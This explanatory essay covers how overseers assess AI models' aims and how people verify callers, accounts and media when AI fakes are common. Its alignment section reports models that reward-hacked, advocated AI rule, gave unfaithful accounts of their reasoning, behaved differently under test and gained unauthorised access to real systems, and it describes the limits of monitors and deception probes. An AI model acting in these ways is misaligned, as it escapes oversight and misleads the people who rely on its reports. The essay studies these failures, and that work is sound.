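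Asking a model the same question thousands of times helps overseers find rare or inconsistent behaviour. It doesn't expose a false answer that the model gives every time, because 3,000 identical replies show only that the answer is consistent. Even if one reply in 3,000 is revealing, a person or another AI model still has to recognise it.

### When a change in aims appeared in ordinary chat

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" provide the best evidence that conversation can reveal a change in aims. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would wish for or whom it would invite to dinner.

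On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI rule over humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

When Betley and colleagues used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the resulting model did not become misaligned. Apparently, the first model became misaligned because the assistant in its training examples was harming someone who trusted it.

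An auditor who asked each of the eight questions twice would have at least a 97% chance of seeing a misaligned answer. But nobody had trained these models to give better answers after the flawed code changed them, which a developer who noticed the problem would probably do.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and had also become misaligned more generally. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

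Bad answers in chat are good evidence that something has gone wrong, but good answers are much weaker evidence that nothing has, particularly when the developer has trained the model on conversations like the overseer's.

### Do models describe themselves accurately?

An overseer could ask a model about its aims, but even a true answer may not come from the model examining itself. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for a language model. It may give that answer only because it was trained to. A report is evidence of an internal state only if the report changes when the state does, and a model's statement that it values honesty may not meet that condition even if it is true.

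AI models sometimes describe themselves incorrectly. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Written reasoning may become an even worse guide if training also rewards it for looking good. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) highlights the company's disclosure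 that its training had exposed models' visible reasoning to grading.

Models do better when they describe their general habits. In another experiment from early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose the riskier of two options, using examples that never described the choices as risky. The model then described its attitude to risk as bold. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a Llama model correctly predicted its own answers to hypothetical questions about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the Llama model's past answers, was right about 32% of the time. The Llama model evidently had some information about itself that an outside observer lacked, but its advantage did not extend to more complex tasks.

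Lindsey's experiments tested more directly whether models can report their internal states. As a language model processes text, it produces patterns of numbers called activations. Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average pattern for other words. In the main test, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added the resulting pattern to them in some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

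With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and identified the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. A "yes" was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contained an injection and the models answered "no" whenever they failed, the chance of an injection after a "no" would still be 44%.

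The models did much worse without an explanation of the test. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 answered "yes" in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Only two of the 50 answers after an injection suggested that the model had noticed its own internal state.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model said it had intended the word and gave a reason. Its answer about its intention depended on a real internal state, which counts in favour of self-reports, but it had made up the reason.

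*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection test with large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify the injected concept. Such detection would be of limited use to an overseer, who needs to know what a model's aims are.

An aim that shapes behaviour across thousands of tasks is also much more complicated than an injected word, and none of the injection experiments tested whether models could report such an aim. Models may get better at reporting on themselves, since the two most capable models in Lindsey's study did best. But among the rest, more capable models were not consistently better, and some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often reported injections that had not happened. Training can therefore affect what a model reports about itself as well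 as how warmly it talks.

### Records of behaviour and measurements inside the model

Records show what a system did while working on a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. An overseer who asked Claude whether it respects other people's property would probably not have learned of this.

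Records help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among the missed transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

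That search was large enough to be reassuring about incidents of this kind, but it reveals much less about misconduct that doesn't involve the internet, which the filter didn't cover. The reviewer also came from the same family of models as the systems it reviewed. A model has a shorter record than a person, too, because developers replace models within months, and the new model keeps the name but may behave differently.

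Measurements of a model's internals don't depend on its choice of words. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained a simple detector on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat, and it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. That is a likelihood ratio of at least 95, far higher than anyone could expect from a model's manner. But the researchers already knew which responses were deceptive, and honest answers in difficult situations might set off more false alarms than ordinary chat. The researchers did not think the detector was good enough to rely on as a defence.

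Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim: writing whatever would score well with the systems that grade models in training, even if users disliked the result. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Because there were only four teams, chance or differences in skill could partly explain the result. Access to the training data may also have helped the successful teams more than access to the internals.

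### What outside reviewers accept as evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. The non-public evidence for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) consisted of internal documents, written answers, and interviews with Anthropic's employees, who, unlike a model, have careers and reputations to lose.

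Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make them look safer than they are (Fortune, October 2025). For this reason, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic about how likely Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was to detect misalignment. The assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, so METR thought it might have missed other problems too.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and tests of those models. It says each line of evidence makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

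Experience with earlier models and the test results for the new ones could together justify "very unlikely" if they were independent. But if Anthropic judged its earlier models by similar tests, a flaw in the tests would weaken both. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Readers can check any arguments Claude makes, but reassurance from Claude would add little, because a misaligned model might offer it too.

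In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

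The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models for themselves, so their verdict is about how well Anthropic supported its claim. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

Overseers can take reassurance from a model's limited capability without believing that the model means well. That reassurance will weaken as models improve, so overseers will need better evidence about models' aims. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to do well on the tests.

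## Which checks work when the cues do not?

Records of an AI system's behaviour are useful to its overseers because the system can't improve them by sounding sincere. A father who gets a call from someone crying who sounds like his daughter needs similar evidence, which an impostor can't produce just by imitating her well.

The right check depends on what someone needs to know: who a person is, whether an account belongs to a human, where a file came from, or whether an applicant can do the work they submitted. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Confirming that an account belongs to a human doesn't rule out fraud, since most swindlers are human, and a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

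### Confirming who is calling

A second-channel check means confirming a request by a separate route already known to be genuine. For example, a father who gets a call in his daughter's voice hangs up and calls her on the number saved in his phone. A voice clone no longer helps the impostor, who would now need control of her phone or number. The father must choose the route himself, because a number supplied by the caller may lead to the impostor.

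Suppose half of the urgent callers who want money are impostors. In the table below, the figures for listening come from Barrington and colleagues' test of short clips, and the rest are invented.

| What the father learns | Genuine emergencies | Impostor calls | Likelihood ratio | Remaining chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voice sounds real | 67% | 39% | 1.7 | 37% |
| The caller knows the family's secret word | 70% | 2% | 35 | 3% |
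| His daughter confirms the accident on her own number | 80% | 1% | 80 | 1% |
| Nobody answers her number | 20% | 19% | 1.05 | 49% |

Listening more closely would not close this gap. Even if a father caught 80% of clones and accepted 80% of real voices, a voice he accepted would still have a 20% chance of being fraudulent. If he calls back and his daughter confirms the accident, that chance falls to about 1%. In most impostor calls, she answers and says she has had no accident, so he knows the call was fraudulent. If nobody answers, he has learned almost nothing and needs to try another route, such as calling the friend she is travelling with.

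A secret word is a proof of knowledge that a family sets up in advance. Unlike a pet name, it has no everyday use, so it doesn't have to appear in any message or photograph. It stops working if someone posts it in the family group chat or tells it to a caller who claims to have forgotten it. A genuine caller, such as a frightened daughter, may also forget it. With the figures in the table, 30% of genuine callers and 98% of impostors fail to give the word, so nearly one in four callers who fail is genuine.

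The two checks therefore work best together. City of Bloomington's *AI Voice Scams* (2024) advises residents to hang up if a caller doesn't know the family password, and to contact the person directly by a verified route after any call for help. Michigan Public (2024) similarly advises asking for the word and then calling the relative's real number.

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) also recommends a secret word. For calls that seem to come from a bank or other organisation, it recommends hanging up, looking up the organisation's number and calling it. But it also advises listening closely to a caller's tone and word choice, and looking for distorted hands or unrealistic teeth in images. The advice on listening could do harm if a convincing voice persuades someone to skip the call-back.

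The FBI cites no trial of its advice, and support for these checks comes mainly from reasoning about how they work and from a few incidents. In 2024, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. When the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up. At Arup, the employee could have avoided the loss by contacting head office before the first transfer.

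Calling back confirms who made the request, but not that the real finance chief is honest or that nobody is forcing her to ask. It also takes time, and a junior employee may be afraid to question an executive. A company can make calling back easier by requiring it for every transfer above a certain sum, so that employees can check a request without implying that it's fake.

### Proving that a user is human

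A forum or marketplace may not need to know who its users are, but it does need to know that a thousand accounts don't all belong to one person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that would show this without revealing the holder's identity. It relies on two things AI systems can't do, which are to pass as a person offline and to break modern cryptography. The system would work as follows:

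1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not already received a credential from it. A passport could serve as evidence, because its holder once had to complete the necessary steps in person.
2. The issuer gives the person a credential to store on their phone, and keeps as little information about them as possible.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns that the user has a valid credential and, if it needs to know, that they haven't used it there before.
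4. The website knows the user by a pseudonym that works only on that site. The issuer and other websites can't link it to the person's other activity, even if they pool their records.
5. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm their identity again from time to time, which makes stolen or sold credentials less useful.

Such a credential could make penalties effective again. A freelancer with a bad review could not escape it by opening a new account, and the student who submitted 7.7 million comments on net neutrality could have submitted only a few. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, each allowing one credential per person, so that no single organisation controls access. Each person could then hold perhaps five credentials, too few to imitate a crowd.

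A personhood credential can stop one person from running a hundred dating profiles at once, but it does not show that the holder is honest or is the one typing. Someone running a romance scam could verify one profile and let an AI agent write the messages. If a website doesn't limit how often each person can use a credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people pass the check and then hand the accounts to bots.

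The cryptography protects only the credential. Websites could still track users through their browsers, or trick them into uploading a passport by claiming their credential needs renewing. People who doubt they are anonymous may speak less freely, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. A system based on official documents would also exclude many people at first, since about 850 million have none. Even a voluntary credential could become hard to refuse if others assume anyone without one is a bot.

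The best-known system in use comes from World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are a human who hasn't enrolled before. Nearly 18 million people had completed the check by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so the lack of a World ID is almost no evidence that an account belongs to a bot.

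Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign have announced support for World ID, but World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). World's app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but people still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Anyone who lives far from an Orb, or doesn't want their eyes scanned, can't get this proof.

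*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a version for Zoom that became generally available to business customers the same month. It compares the Orb's photograph, which the user keeps on their phone, with a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the person's video. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but employers can extend this to 30 days, so weeks after the check it may give colleagues little evidence of who is using the account.

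The badge might have helped at Arup, where the fake colleagues would probably not have had one. But a missing badge would have been a warning only if the real colleagues normally had theirs, and the badge would not have confirmed anyone's name or job. So far there is evidence that companies are trying the system, but not that it reduces fraud. Two of the early partners, Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm, had bought World's cryptocurrency token.

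Several regulators have objected to how World collects data. Torpey reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there, and the Philippine privacy commission told it to stop operating. Both found that people's consent was invalid because World had offered them tokens. World now proposes to put Orbs in clients' offices. This raises a similar problem, because employees may not feel free to refuse a scan their employer has arranged.

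Personhood credentials don't have to involve eye scans. Adler and colleagues say an existing system, British Columbia's Person Credential, is close to what they have in mind.

### Finding out where a file came from

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing where the file came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Leica released the first consumer camera to attach these records in October 2023, and some image generators now do so too.

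The camera or image generator computes a short code from the picture's contents, adds information such as the date and the device, and signs the resulting record with a secret key. Software that reads the record computes the code again and checks the signature. If someone has altered the picture since, the codes no longer match.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an encoder makes small changes that people can't easily see or hear, and a decoder later finds the pattern. A robust watermark can survive some editing, and it can carry a number that leads back to a lost provenance record. The report therefore recommends using watermarks and provenance records together. Watermarks work less well in text, since paraphrasing can remove them and short passages are hard to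 check. If the public has access to a detector, a forger could also keep altering a file until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

A valid record shows who signed a file, but not whether its content is true, so viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer. Someone could also mislead viewers with an accurate record, for example by using AI to retouch a corner of a genuine photograph so that a platform labels the whole picture as AI-edited. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of an image was edited.

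The records can also be wrong. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested the C2PA standard and the software that reads it. They describe someone using a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon withdrew the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid. The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel phone, and a checking tool did not detect the change because the phone stores the location outside the signed part of the file.

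Genuine records can also fail the check. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of the system passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that people should not yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. The Pixel phone and a January 2026 version of the standard include some of the changes they suggested, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

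### What happens to the records online

Most viewers never see a provenance record, because screenshots and most uploads remove it. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, journalists posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight social platforms. None of the platforms kept the record, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was artificial.

Labelling has improved slowly. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. One reason is that companies use different formats. Instagram recognised some images made with Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and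 YouTube did not read the kind of data Meta had attached, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

A missing label is weak evidence that an image is real. In the March test, 86% of the AI images on Instagram had no label. If half of the images someone sees there are AI-generated and no real ones are labelled, an unlabelled image still has a 46% chance of being AI-generated.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter forgers from removing a file's record, people would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, which makes sense only if genuine files have records too. Suppose 5% of genuine photographs keep a camera's record and no fakes have one. Missing records would then be only 1.05 times as common among fakes as among genuine photographs. If 95% of genuine photographs kept a record, missing records would be 20 times as common among fakes. But honest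 people whose photographs lacked a record would come under suspicion, including those with old phones and those who had removed the data for their own safety.

People respond to provenance information, though not always correctly. In a 2023 experiment with 595 people, Kevin Feng and colleagues found that it often made participants doubt deceptive media. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media. The contradictory and expired records that Golaszewski and colleagues found could therefore harm trust in honest media. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that an "AI-generated" label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. Its effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false.

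### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required some labelling since 2 August 2026. According to *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a form that software can detect. People must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless this is obvious.

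Anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake, or to write published text on matters of public interest, has to disclose it. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it, as described in IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Steptoe, providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. The requirement now applies to old and new systems, but nobody has to mark content in circulation before August, as another law firm, Cobalt, explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL. The European Commission's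 *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code with practical steps for complying.

The marking requirement took full effect only days ago, so nobody can yet measure how well it works. It should increase the share of AI content that is marked when it is generated. But these duties fall on the companies that build AI systems and those who use them, so they don't ensure that a social network will keep or display the mark. A fraudster can also run an open-source model with the watermarking code removed. Most labels will then be on content from honest users, and people tend to trust users less when they disclose that they used AI.

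### Testing effort and ability

A provenance record could show that a person wrote an application without AI, but an employer mainly wants to know whether that person can do the job. Hiring research from before ChatGPT offers some guidance on what to use instead of written applications. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of studies and estimated how strongly different methods correlated with later job performance:

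| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview, with set questions and scoring rules | 0.42 |
| Work sample | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

Interviews and work samples, like oral exams, will predict this well today only if the candidate has no hidden help. An employer can prevent hidden help by supervising the candidate in person, but this burdens people who live far away, care for children or can't take a day off. And if the job involves working with AI, a test that bans it may favour people who are good at a task they will seldom do.

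A paid trial moves part of the cost to the employer. Trying out five finalists at $200 each costs $1,000, which may be reasonable for a permanent job but not for a $150 task on Freelancer.com. Payment helps applicants who can't afford to work for free, but those who already have a job may still be unable to spare a week.

Relying on track records puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Sackett and colleagues' figure for years of experience also suggests that a long record may predict little unless it shows how well the person worked. The record must belong to the applicant too, so a marketplace needs some way to stop people from buying established accounts.

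Employers could also charge a fee to apply, in place of the effort that AI has removed. Suppose a job is worth $100 to whoever gets it, and a paid trial gives an able applicant a 10% chance of being hired and a weak one a 2% chance. Applying is then worth $10 on average to the able applicant and $2 to the weak one, so a $5 fee deters only the weak one. Without the trial, both might have a 6% chance, so applying would be worth $6 to each and the fee would deter neither. A fee therefore helps an employer identify able applicants only if another check already distinguishes them to some extent.

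Some websites charge for accounts to keep bots out. Adler and colleagues object that a five-dollar fee is a few minutes' pay for one programmer and several hours' pay for another. They add that fees won't stop the most profitable abuse, because a fraudster who hopes to steal $15,000 will willingly pay for a subscription.

Rationing can make people give something up to send a signal, without charging them money. In an online dating experiment published in 2015, Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle gave participants a small number of free virtual roses to attach to their proposals. A proposal with a rose was more likely to be accepted, presumably because the sender could not give one to everybody. The American Economic Association has used the same idea since 2006, letting each job candidate signal special interest to two employers. AI can't reduce what the sender gives up, which is the chance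 to send the signal to someone else. But the ration has to apply to people rather than accounts, so an open website would need something like a personhood credential.

### Teaching people to spot fakes

Governments and employers could instead train people to recognise fakes, and some evidence suggests this can work. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary viewers who had a five-minute lesson caught 51% of generated faces, while those who had no lesson caught 31%.

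That is the best evidence of a lasting effect, but it concerns how well people remember faults in generators that don't change. A fraudster can switch to a newer program. Similar training has also done little for people judging voices or prose. Regular training may be worthwhile for claims handlers and others who see the same kinds of fake every week. Most people would do better to practise what to do when someone asks for money, because calling a saved number works the same way whichever program produced the voice.
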